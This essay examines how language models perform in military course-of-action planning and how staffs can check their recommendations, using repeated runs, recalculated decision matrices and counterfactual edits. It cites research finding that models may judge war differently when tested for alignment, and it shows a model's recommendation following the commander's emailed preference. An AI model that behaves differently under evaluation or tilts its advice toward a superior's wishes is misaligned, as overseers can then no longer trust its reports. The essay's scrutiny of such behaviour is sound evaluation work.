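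The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, so it would have failed doctrine's feasibility test. The players noticed only after 30 minutes, and the delay nearly lost them the game. Even after they noticed, one deferred to the software, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and to anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first idea they hear.

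A human chief of staff who confidently presented a bad plan might have had the same effect, but the game included no such team for comparison. The episode is still a useful warning against asking for a plan too early. If officers had estimated their own resources first, they would have had something to compare the plan with.

In a separate exercise on 1 July, trainee Army strategists drew up a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. Neither the trainees nor the software mentioned Taiwan, which was not in the scenario. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI's design prevents it from reasoning about unprecedented situations. One omission by one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the trainees missed the same point. GPT-4o is also an old model by late 2026. Wilcox and Metcalf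 call the evidence from both exercises anecdotal.

They also make a more practical complaint: in other experiments with Army staff officers, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering material over long periods. The first two weaknesses fit the time and distance errors at Fort Polk. A headquarters can reduce such errors by using ordinary routing software for the arithmetic and the model to write up the result, but an officer still has to check that the inputs are correct.

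### Thunderforge and the Army's research tools

Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project led by Scale AI, has more ambitious aims than the Air Force sprints. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of the legal and moral risks of using language models in military decisions, quotes the project's stated purposes, which include drafting operations plans and orders and "automated wargaming of courses of action". A system that did all this well would help with most of the stages doctrine expects before a decision briefing.

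No independent results from Thunderforge appear to be public. The vendor advertises a 36 per cent saving in planning time, but even if that figure is accurate, a plan produced faster can still rest on a false assumption.

The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT, which the laboratory later took to Fort Irwin, has a longer public record. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich tested it in a military version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. They gave a language model the mission and information about the forces and terrain, and it wrote COAs that the game could carry out. They scored the COAs by points earned in the game and losses on each side. *MA-Bench* (2026) points out that COA-GPT drew on excerpts from doctrine, but its evaluation measured how simulated engagements turned out, not whether the COAs were doctrinally correct.

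Winning in simulation is some evidence that a COA is sound, since one that loses every game probably has a flaw, but it is little evidence that the reasons given for the COA are correct. A plan might win because the simulated enemy reacts slowly, while the written rationale attributes its success to a feint that didn't deceive the enemy. A real enemy who reacts quickly would defeat that plan.

The Army Cyber Institute is building another tool, which would let commanders explore COAs by simulation during live operations. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports that early work demonstrates the system's feasibility, although the full system is unfinished. This means the Army can probably build the tool, but it does not show that the tool's COAs are feasible.

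### Asking the same question twice

All these trials report what software recommended, but a staff also needs to know whether it would have recommended the same thing on another run. Suppose a model recommends the ford in 70 of 100 runs and the bridge in the other 30. The chance that any two independent runs agree is

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, or 58 per cent.

An officer who runs the model once will see one recommendation and fluent reasons for it. The screen may not show that the recommendation is only slightly more consistent across repeated runs than a coin toss.

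According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues tested language models in simulated military crises in 2024 and found that the models changed their decisions when the researchers reworded the prompt or just ran it again. The benchmark builds on that work with a design that a military trial could borrow. It repeats each scenario, shuffles the order of the possible answers, and adds a framing sentence to otherwise identical scenarios. If a model switches from crossing a river at the ford to crossing at the bridge because the bridge is now option A, its choice depends on something no commander would accept as a reason.

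The same paper cites work by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues on wargames among invented nations. Models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. Such shifts may be proper when the facts change, but they are a problem when only the wording does.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) offers less formal evidence from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Repeating the conversations on different days, sometimes with small changes, led to similar observations. But Copilot gave contradictory answers within a single conversation, first that language models handle wargames well and then that they are unsuitable for wargames.

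Test conditions may also affect a model's answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises this concern in its title. Alignment refers to whether a model behaves as people intend. If a model's military judgements change when it is being tested, a good score in a trial may not predict how well it performs in a headquarters.

Most of this research concerns crisis decisions by governments, which differ greatly from tactical problems such as a brigade's river crossing. Some variation is also useful in planning, because a staff that asks for three COAs wants them to differ, and repeated runs can supply ideas that a single run would miss. Consistency matters most when the staff asks which COA is best, because the commander may treat the answer as expert advice. There is no published rate of agreement between repeated runs for any of the military trials described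 here.

### What the organisers scored

Set against the ten doctrinal requirements, the trials cover only a small part of what a staff must show.

| Trial | Main sponsor | What organisers scored or observed | Closest doctrinal requirement | Score for the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | US Air Force | Decision time, valid solutions, errors | Viability, in part | None published |
| DASH 2 | US Air Force | Speed, quantity, validity of weapon choices | Viability, mainly feasibility | None published |
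| DASH 3 | US Air Force | Speed, viability and tactical validity | Viability, mainly feasibility | None published |
| MASH | US Air Force | Speed and volume; quality by an unstated measure | Viability, in part | None published |
| Fort Polk | US Army brigade | Time to produce orders, errors caught | Facts | No; officers devised the COAs |
| War College game | US Army War College | How players responded to a flawed plan | Viability, mainly feasibility | No |
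| COA-GPT | Army Research Laboratory | Points and losses in a simulation | Wargaming, in part | No |

The published results include little on assumptions, risk in each phase, or a fair comparison of COAs against the commander's criteria. DASH 2 came closest to such a comparison because its software ranked options by the commander's intent, but the organisers gave no figure for how well the rankings matched that intent. The results also lack wargaming against an enemy's most likely and most dangerous COAs. A staff recommending a river crossing needs all of this, though a battle manager choosing a weapon may not.

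Two recent tests for language models come closer to grading staff work. *MA-Bench* marks planning briefs against criteria tied to US joint planning doctrine. It grades what a brief determines and gives no credit for fluent prose. It weights serious errors more heavily, and some failures carry a veto. This suits planning because a brief that gets 19 of 20 points right but omits the enemy's artillery should not score 95 per cent.

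*WARBENCH* (2026) does something similar for the law. Three experts in military law broke legal principles down into checklists, which a second language model uses to assess each COA. It checks whether the model that generated the COA identified the necessary constraints and stayed within the permitted actions. The checklists narrow the second model's task, but an officer would still want a lawyer to read any plan that might be used.

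Both approaches can help show whether a COA and its supporting arguments are correct and complete, but neither measures whether the stated reasons are faithful.

Organisers of the Air Force sprints already have most of what they would need to test those reasons counterfactually. When a tool recommends an infrared weapon and gives clear skies as the reason, they could change the forecast to cloud and see whether the recommendation changes. At eight seconds a run, a hundred repetitions would take about 13 minutes.

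## Do explanations help people reject bad recommendations?

Explanations do not reliably help people reject bad recommendations. In several experiments, people who saw a model's reasons accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones. Explanations have helped in some tasks, probably because people could check the reasons themselves. This matters for planning because doctrine relies on people, from the specialists in the wargame to the commander at the decision briefing, to catch errors by asking questions.

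### Counting both kinds of mistake

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A tester has to count the two separately, because someone who accepts everything never rejects good advice but never catches an error either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance to include both accepting an AI's incorrect output and handing it a decision it should not make. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

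Suppose a staff reviews 100 AI-generated COAs without written reasons, then a comparable 100 with them. In each set, 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. The numbers are invented.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound COAs accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Flawed COAs accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| All COAs accepted, out of 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 82 |

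Agreement and correct decisions both rise, so a trial that reported only those two figures would make the reasons look successful. But the staff now catches six flawed COAs instead of 12. The reasons save 16 sound COAs from rejection and let six more flawed ones through, so they do harm overall if accepting a flawed COA is more than about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The brigade may lose a few hours to replanning if the staff rejects a sound crossing, but it could lose its tanks if the staff accepts a flawed one.

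### Reasons that raise acceptance

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people work with chatbots, the explanations did not make people and AI perform better together. Much of the early research was on systems that highlighted words or listed important features. Language models write fluent prose instead, and two newer studies measured the effect of that prose separately for right and wrong answers.

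*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked 308 American adults yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw a model's answer, either right or wrong, with or without an explanation and clickable sources.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems each, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, much like a commander reading an engineer's calculation. They earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

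| Study | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| | Answer and argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| | Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
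| | Answer and summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| | Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the first study, explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When a wrong answer had no sources, adding an explanation cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 per cent. That drop may be the most worrying result for a planning process that depends on questions. Sources alone helped people reject wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of the benefit. Participants accepted wrong answers unusually often throughout, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

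Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for post-hoc explanations than for full reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Each group of 25 people judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

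### Explanations that helped

The best recent result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with an AI's answers, of which 60 per cent were right. People who saw only the AI's answers accepted 62.5 per cent of the right ones and corrected 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones. For people who also saw a model's explanation, those figures were 89.2 and 47.5 per cent. This group got 72.5 per cent of the questions right overall, which was better than the AI alone, but still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

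Explanations did not help with visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy was 37 per cent at first, 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and 49 per cent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

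Cohen and colleagues conclude that the form of help should match the task. One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check each step of an explanation against the text of a logic question, which contains everything they need, while a sentence about a pattern of shapes is harder to check. The Brazil question fits this account. One wrong explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, yet its answer was that Brazil had more than two-thirds. Kim and colleagues found that participants did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this.

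Past cases can also give people something to compare a recommendation with. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues in which showing similar examples improved people's performance, but highlighting the important parts of the input did not. A planner might learn more from reading about two earlier crossings of similar rivers and how they turned out than from another paragraph arguing for the recommended ford.

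A march timetable resembles the logic questions because an officer can check whether 90 tanks at ten an hour take nine hours. A forecast of enemy intent offers much less to check, and citing sources may not make up for that. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that sources increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored them when the question was subjective.

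### Why a convincing reason is weak evidence

People often judge an explanation by qualities that have little to do with whether it is right. Many participants in *Trust Me on This* preferred the worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Staffs want the same qualities in a briefing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion, even when researchers had put errors in its reasoning. People who agreed more also noticed fewer errors. A commander who already prefers the southern route may therefore be the least likely to notice a flaw in the argument for it.

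Readers are also poor judges of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 per cent of the post-hoc arguments but only 57 per cent of the full reasoning traces. A different model had written the post-hoc arguments, so they could not have been accounts of the first model's reasoning.

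*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. Such a system can also make a convincing case for a bad COA, so a staff cannot assume that a convincing case means the COA is good.

### Stated uncertainty and the cost of checking

Telling people how sure a model is can make them more careful, but they may reject good advice along with bad. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), marking uncertain words or withholding a direct answer reduced overreliance, but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions. People could not tell which answers with the same score were right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of ten claims about the crossing a confidence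 of 80 per cent, the staff can expect about two to be wrong but does not know which.

A source is useful only if somebody opens it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they had one. When the model's answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding sources increased the average time spent on a question by about 30 seconds. At that rate, checking 40 claims would take 20 minutes.

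*Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile. A headquarters can give staff more reason to check by having the commander ask who confirmed each critical fact. It can also make checking easier by linking the bridge's load limit to the exact line of the survey rather than to a 60-page document.

### Evidence from soldiers and security tasks

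The largest experiment on automation bias in a security task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random and came without reasons.

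Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people rely on it more. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who were good at the task in practice also changed their answers less often. These rates count both good and bad changes, so they do not by themselves measure whether people relied on AI appropriately.

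*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, comparing them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, the estimated chance of switching to it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. The paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower, apparently because the total includes trials with correct advice.

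The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include people who were already right and kept their answer, which is not algorithm aversion.

Cadets were also more willing to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, which is a sensible reason to trust advice. Their training may explain the results, but the experiment cannot prove it, partly because the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier. The experiment also doesn't show that experience protects people from bad advice, since the cadets were about 22 and had not yet served as officers. Army officers trusted Donovan's unworkable plan at the War College, which is anecdotal evidence that experience may not protect them.

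Soldiers can also trust machines too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

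The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations of the system's recommendations. But willingness to approve a strike does not show whether approving it was right. If the extra detail raised approval of good and bad recommendations equally, it would have removed the aversion without helping anyone tell them apart. The Australian Army Research Centre, which tested people in realistic simulations involving lethal decisions, also warns researchers not to assume that users always give weight to an AI tool's output.

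There is less evidence on senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found only limited differences in trust between ranks. The survey measured whether officers said they trusted AI, not whether they followed its recommendations, and the two can differ.

In a review of military decision support, CSET warns that language models can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and that stress may worsen existing biases. An organisation may also rely on a system because it seems easy to use, particularly in an extreme situation when it is willing to take more risk. The experiments above give a better idea than the review of how often people follow bad advice.

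### Who objects at hour 20?

Suppose a captain in the logistics section notices, at hour 20 of a 23-hour planning cycle like Fort Polk's, that the crossing timetable leaves no time for refuelling. The slides are finished, the colonel has praised the draft, and the battalions are waiting. The captain would readily ask about refuelling if the plan were a rough sketch, but may wonder whether somebody else has already dealt with it when the plan is polished and comes with a page of reasons.

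None of the experiments described here tested that situation. The aircraft task gave people seven or ten seconds, with no colleagues to persuade and no superior to contradict. People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but that is weak evidence of how a staff that has been awake all night would behave. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams, which could begin to provide better evidence. The section chiefs at Fort Polk did catch errors, but the share they missed is unknown.

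Rank probably matters because leaders influence what their subordinates consider acceptable. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they have seen others trust it, and that military leaders set the norms for using it. If the colonel praises the draft before the logistics section reads it, the section may take the praise as evidence that the plan works. Asking the most junior specialist to speak first would avoid this, although these studies did not test this approach.

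Questions at the briefing also come too late for options the software has already left out. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that AI workflows can filter the options before a commander weighs any of them. The captain can challenge the timetable for the ford but may not know that the model excluded the northern bridge as an option.

### What might improve the questioning

One proposed remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer, with the odds falling by about 42 per cent for each point on a five-point confidence scale. But confidence can also lead people to reject good advice. In the visual puzzles, people who answered first were right only about 50 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer, although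 they had been told that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time.

A staff can form a first view without writing a complete COA. Before opening the model's proposal, the logistics section could write down how much fuel and how many bridging vehicles it has, and the engineers could estimate how many tanks can cross per hour. This takes little time and gives each section its own figures to compare with the model's.

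Assigning a critic is another option, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people were better at identifying flawed claims when given questions meant to make them reason about a model's answer. The executive officer at Fort Polk used AI as a critic, but the Modern War Institute article does not measure whether the AI's questions uncovered more mistakes. A human critic would need enough time to investigate and enough authority to delay the briefing. If the same model writes both the plan and the objections, it may overlook the same problem in both.

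There is more direct evidence for showing people the case against a recommendation. In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, and 58 per cent when they saw only the argument in favour. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance, but presenting both sides takes little effort and fits doctrine, which already calls for the disadvantages of every COA. The staff could have one officer argue for the ford and another for the bridge, so that the commander sees more than a short list of minor drawbacks at the end of a favourable slide.

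*Is That Clear?* reports that making users deliberate can reduce overreliance, even though they rate the experience less favourably. A trial that asks officers only whether they liked the explanations could therefore favour the wrong design. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) proposes adding compulsory reflection phases to planning exercises, and CSET recommends training and qualifying users. Both proposals are reasonable, but neither source tests whether they would help officers catch more flawed plans.

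A headquarters could test these remedies in its own exercises by secretly adding flaws to some AI-generated COAs and leaving others sound. It would count how many of each kind the staff accepted with and without each remedy. With only 20 flawed COAs in each condition, even catching 12 instead of six could be due to chance, so several headquarters would need to pool their results.

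## What can a staff check without trusting the model's explanation?

A staff can check the facts, the arithmetic, the comparison and much of the tactical logic of a COA without relying on the model's explanation. The staff can also test that explanation by editing the prompt and running the model again. This section uses the brigade at the river as its example, with invented figures.

The brigade must have 90 tanks across by dawn on Thursday, at 05:00. Darkness falls at 21:00 on Wednesday. A language model with access to the staff's files has drafted three COAs:

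- COA A sends the tanks over the northern bridge, within range of the enemy's artillery, while a smaller force feigns a crossing in the south.
- COA B sends them through the southern ford, where engineers can mark two lanes.
- COA C has the engineers build a floating bridge between the two sites.

The model recommends B and gives protection as the deciding reason, because few enemy guns can reach the ford. The files also contain the email in which the commander mentions liking the southern route.

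### Facts and arithmetic

The staff starts with the claims that must be true for B to succeed. For each one, an officer opens the original source or asks whoever is responsible, such as the dam's operator for the water level, the engineers for the lanes, or the intelligence section for the guns. Asking the model to confirm its own figure adds very little evidence.

Some claims depend on several others. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) gives the example of a commander who assumes that a battalion will arrive within 30 days. Whether it does depends on loading time, usable ports, the weather and the enemy. The ford's rate of 20 tanks an hour similarly depends on both lanes staying open.

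Next, the staff recomputes whatever it can. The march to the ford is 60 km, and the column moves at 20 km/h at night, so the lead tank needs 3 hours, but the model's timetable allows 2 hours 15 minutes. After the lead tank arrives, the engineers need 45 minutes to mark the lanes. At 20 tanks an hour, the 90 tanks then need 4 hours 30 minutes to cross.

| | Model's timetable | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
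| Lead tank sets off | 21:00 | 21:00 |
| Lead tank reaches the ford | 23:15 | 00:00 |
| Lanes ready | 00:00 | 00:45 |
| Last tank across | 04:30 | 05:15 |

The column now finishes crossing 15 minutes late instead of 30 minutes early, so the last five tanks cross in daylight. B misses the deadline in the brigade's orders and fails the suitability test until the staff repairs it. Everything else timed to the column's arrival is wrong too. For example, smoke that the artillery planned to fire at 23:15 would probably have blown away before the first tank arrived.

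One way to fix the plan is to send the engineers ahead, so that the lanes are ready when the lead tank arrives at midnight. The last tank then crosses at 04:30, as the model had planned. But an enemy patrol might find the engineers working on the bank without the tanks, so the staff has to add that to B's risks.

Recomputing the march time exposed the error without anyone needing to find out why the model wrote 2 hours 15 minutes. The planners at Fort Polk found timing errors of about this size. Their Modern War Institute article uses the term "hidden confidence" for polished text that is wrong and has nothing to mark the error. Recomputing catches only errors in the calculation. If the road is so bad that the column can manage only 15 km/h, the march takes four hours, and the corrected timetable is also wrong. The Army guide prints movement rates for different kinds of terrain, so the staff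 can at least compare its own figure with those.

### Recalculating the decision matrix

In the version of the decision matrix used here, the staff ranks the COAs on each criterion, with 1 as the best, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each COA. The lowest total is best. The commander has given tempo a weight of 3, protection a weight of 2, and sustainment (keeping the force supplied) and simplicity a weight of 1 each. The table shows each rank, with the weighted value in brackets.

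| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 3 | 1 (3) | 2 (6) | 3 (9) |
| Protection | 2 | 3 (6) | 1 (2) | 2 (4) |
| Sustainment | 1 | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 1 (1) |
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 3 (3) |
| Total | | 13 | 12 | 17 |

The model's sums are right, and B wins by one point. An officer should change the weights to see how secure that lead is. With tempo weighted at 4, A and B tie at 14. With tempo at 5, A wins with 15 to B's 16. If tempo stays at 3 and protection drops to 1, A wins with 10 to B's 11. Few commanders could say with confidence that tempo should be weighted 3 rather than 5, so the matrix gives little reason to prefer B.

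The result also depends on C, which nobody is likely to choose. If the staff deletes C and re-ranks A and B, A wins by 10 to 11. C had ranked between them on protection, which put A two ranks behind B instead of one. A model that adds a weak third option can therefore change which of the serious options wins.

Marine Corps University's teaching module *6-16 Rank Comparison* says that ranking in this way minimises perceptual bias. It may do so when the ranks are added up, but people still choose the criteria, the weights and most of the ranks.

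Staff can also apply weights backwards. In a table where the lowest total wins, a weight increases the penalty for ranking badly, so the most important criterion needs the largest weight. Officers who remember only that "smaller is better" may give it the smallest. Schropfer (2016) shows the effect with two COAs, each ranked first on one of two criteria. Doubling the weight of the more important criterion makes the COA that is better on it win by 4 to 5. Doubling the other weight makes the wrong COA win by the same score. The Army's own manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), also contained errors in how to weight criteria, and the Army issued a change in April 2016 partly to correct them. A model that learned from older copies, or from staff work that followed them, might repeat those errors.

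Schropfer also warns against making the top weight so large that the other criteria stop mattering, and would keep it at least one below the sum of the other weights. That limits tempo to 3 here, and both of the earlier changes that put A ahead break the rule. But raising sustainment to 3 follows the rule and still puts A ahead, 17 to 18. The rule is also stricter than it needs to be with three COAs, because one COA can be two ranks ahead of another on a lower-weighted criterion, which can make up for losing on a heavily weighted one.

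### What the ranks hide

Ranks show the order of the COAs but not how far apart they are. The Army guide warns that adding ranks for fuel and casualties can make one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty. The figures behind the brigade's ranks show a similar problem.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tank across | 03:00 | 04:30 | 05:00 |
| Expected tanks lost | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Supply trucks across by noon | 20 | 10 | 30 |
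| Units that must act at an exact time | 6 | 4 | 9 |

On tempo, A is 90 minutes ahead of B, while B is only 30 minutes ahead of C, yet each gap counts as one rank. Under the guide's alternative, called relative value, the best COA on each measure scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the other gets a score in proportion. B's finishing time is a quarter of the way from the worst to the best, so it scores 25. The highest total wins under this method. With the same facts and the commander's original weights, A now comes first with 410, followed by B with 375 and C with 200.

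Relative value is also flawed, because it stretches every range to fill the scale. Losses of 6, 7 and 8 tanks score 100, 50 and 0, but so would losses of 6, 40 and 74. It also makes the highest total the best, whereas the highest total in the first matrix belongs to C, the worst option. A staff should therefore check that the model has not mixed up the two methods.

The guide recommends showing the commander the raw figures and the definition of each criterion along with the scores. For this crossing, one sentence would probably be more useful than either table: A gets the tanks across an hour and a half sooner than B, but would probably lose two more of them. The commander can then decide whether the time saved is worth losing two more tanks and their crews.

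### Testing the stated reason

The staff can test the model's claim that protection decided its choice. Suppose the original prompt led to B in 19 of 20 runs. An officer changes the loss estimates to seven tanks for every COA and changes nothing else. All three COAs now tie on protection, so each gets rank 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. With the original weights, A should win, 11 to 14. If the model still picks B in 17 of 20 reruns, its stated reason is doubtful.

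Twenty runs are enough to support that conclusion. If the edit had made the model equally likely to choose B or an alternative, it would choose B 17 or more times in only about one in 780 such tests. The model's true rate of choosing B after the edit is probably between 62 and 97 per cent.

These runs are not enough to show that protection had no influence. The fall from 19 to 17 could be due to chance, or the edit could have cut B's share by as much as 30 percentage points. The runs could also miss rare behaviour, since even if all 20 had chosen B, the model might still choose something else up to 14 per cent of the time. And they all use one prompt and one version of the model, so they may not predict how the model will behave after the supplier updates it.

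The edit can fail if an intelligence summary elsewhere in the prompt still places the northern bridge within range of the enemy's guns, because the model can then infer that A is more dangerous. The officer has to change every passage that bears on protection, or accept a weaker test.

If a model keeps recommending B, its recommendation may also not depend on the matrix at all. In that case the model is not applying the commander's criteria, and the staff have good reason to discount its recommendation even if nobody discovers what it does depend on. B may still be a good plan, but the staff should not brief the commander that the model chose it for protection.

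Running the model repeatedly is worthwhile even when no one disputes its explanation. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to write COAs for battalions and tested it on scenarios drafted by senior military professionals. The platform showed promise on some scenarios, but inconsistent output was one of its main limitations.

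### Removing the commander's preference

The email is the most obvious explanation, so the officer restores the loss estimates, deletes the email and runs the prompt another 20 times. Suppose the model now picks B in eight runs instead of 19. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The email probably makes the model at least 25 percentage points more likely to pick B, and the best estimate is 55.

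Each run has to start in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. If the model can search the staff's archive, the officer must also block it from finding the email there. The commander's formal planning guidance should stay in the input. More runs with the email rewritten to favour the north would show whether the recommendation follows the commander's preference in either direction.

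The operations officer can then tell the commander that the model's preference for B largely reflects the commander's own remark. It is easier to keep casual remarks out of the prompt, which takes one officer a few minutes and removes the need to test for their influence afterwards.

### Plans and opponents from other people

Rerunning the model cannot reveal an option that it never offers, so the staff needs a COA from people who have not seen the model's. A Swedish and Norwegian exercise in June 2025 suggests one way to set up the comparison. According to the Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025), three teams of officers on a master's course planned for the same scenario. One used NATO's method without AI, another used it with AI, and the third combined AI with a different planning method. The university reports more creativity and less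 mental strain with AI, but it gives no score for the plans themselves, so the exercise doesn't show whether AI improved them.

A brigade cannot spare three teams, but it could ask two officers to spend 45 minutes at the map before anyone opens the model's output. Suppose they propose sending 30 tanks over the bridge at nightfall, before the enemy expects an attack, and the other 60 through the ford. The staff would then know that the model had treated the two sites as alternatives when the brigade could use both. If the officers also arrive at B, their agreement supports B better than another run of the model would, provided they had not read the commander's email either.

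The wargame lets people who did not draft the plan look for ways it could fail. Under the Army guide, an intelligence officer plays the enemy and realistically tries to win. Liaison officers speak for their own units because they know them best, and a facilitator runs the game so the leader can concentrate on the problem. Planners confirm that each move is physically possible, including the rate of march over difficult ground, which gives them another chance to catch the missing 45 minutes.

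The guide also advises against filling in more than the opening moves of the synchronisation matrix before the game. If the plan changes and somebody forgets to update a cell, the error spreads. A language model will readily produce a complete matrix in advance, and players may read it aloud instead of working out what their units would do.

Suppose the enemy player decides that a patrol hears the engineers at 23:00 and brings up two mortars, which are within range of the far bank by 00:30. The model had ranked B first on protection because of the enemy's long-range guns, and nobody had considered mortars. If B now falls behind C on protection, B's total rises to 14 and A wins with the lower total of 13. The staff might prefer to keep B and send infantry to guard the far bank. Either way, the staff has learned of a threat that it probably would not have found by questioning the model about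 its reasons.

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the use of language models in staff wargaming at the Army's Command and General Staff College. A model could take notes or suggest enemy moves, but the model that drafted B should not also play the enemy.

### Simulations and planners that a staff can inspect

A simulation can play the crossing hundreds of times, which no group of officers can do, but the staff must know how it scores the result. COA-GPT, the Army's research tool, adds ten points when friendly forces destroy an enemy unit or seize important ground, and subtracts ten when they lose a unit or retreat (Gallitelli, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*). It gives each unit one order at the start and cannot change it. Gallitelli links this to higher friendly losses than with methods that keep updating their orders.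 A staff that saw only the final score would not know whether a COA had lost because it was bad or because the simulated units could not react.

Some planning software lets the staff examine the search as well as the score. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, built a planner at the Swedish Defence Research Agency that decides where a battalion's platoons should stand to stop an advancing enemy. It works as follows:

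1. The planner divides the ground into 14 areas, or boxes, where fighting could happen. With 16 platoons there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible placements, too many to try.
2. It starts from 256 widely spread placements and simulates the fighting in each. Losses come from US Army tables, according to the strength of the two sides and the type of attack and defence.
3. It makes new placements by moving a platoon in a good one or combining two good ones, simulates them and discards the worst. For ten platoons, it needs to try only about 4,500.
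4. It groups similar placements and shows the commander the best of each group, so that the options differ.

The score for a placement is

enemy strength remaining + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses,

and the lowest score wins. Strength that the enemy loses no longer remains, so it counts twice. In effect, a unit of surviving enemy strength matters five and a half times as much as a unit of the defender's own. A commander who finds that too careless of friendly lives can ask for a different number and see whether the recommendation changes. With a language model, the officer would have to infer such a trade-off from many runs.

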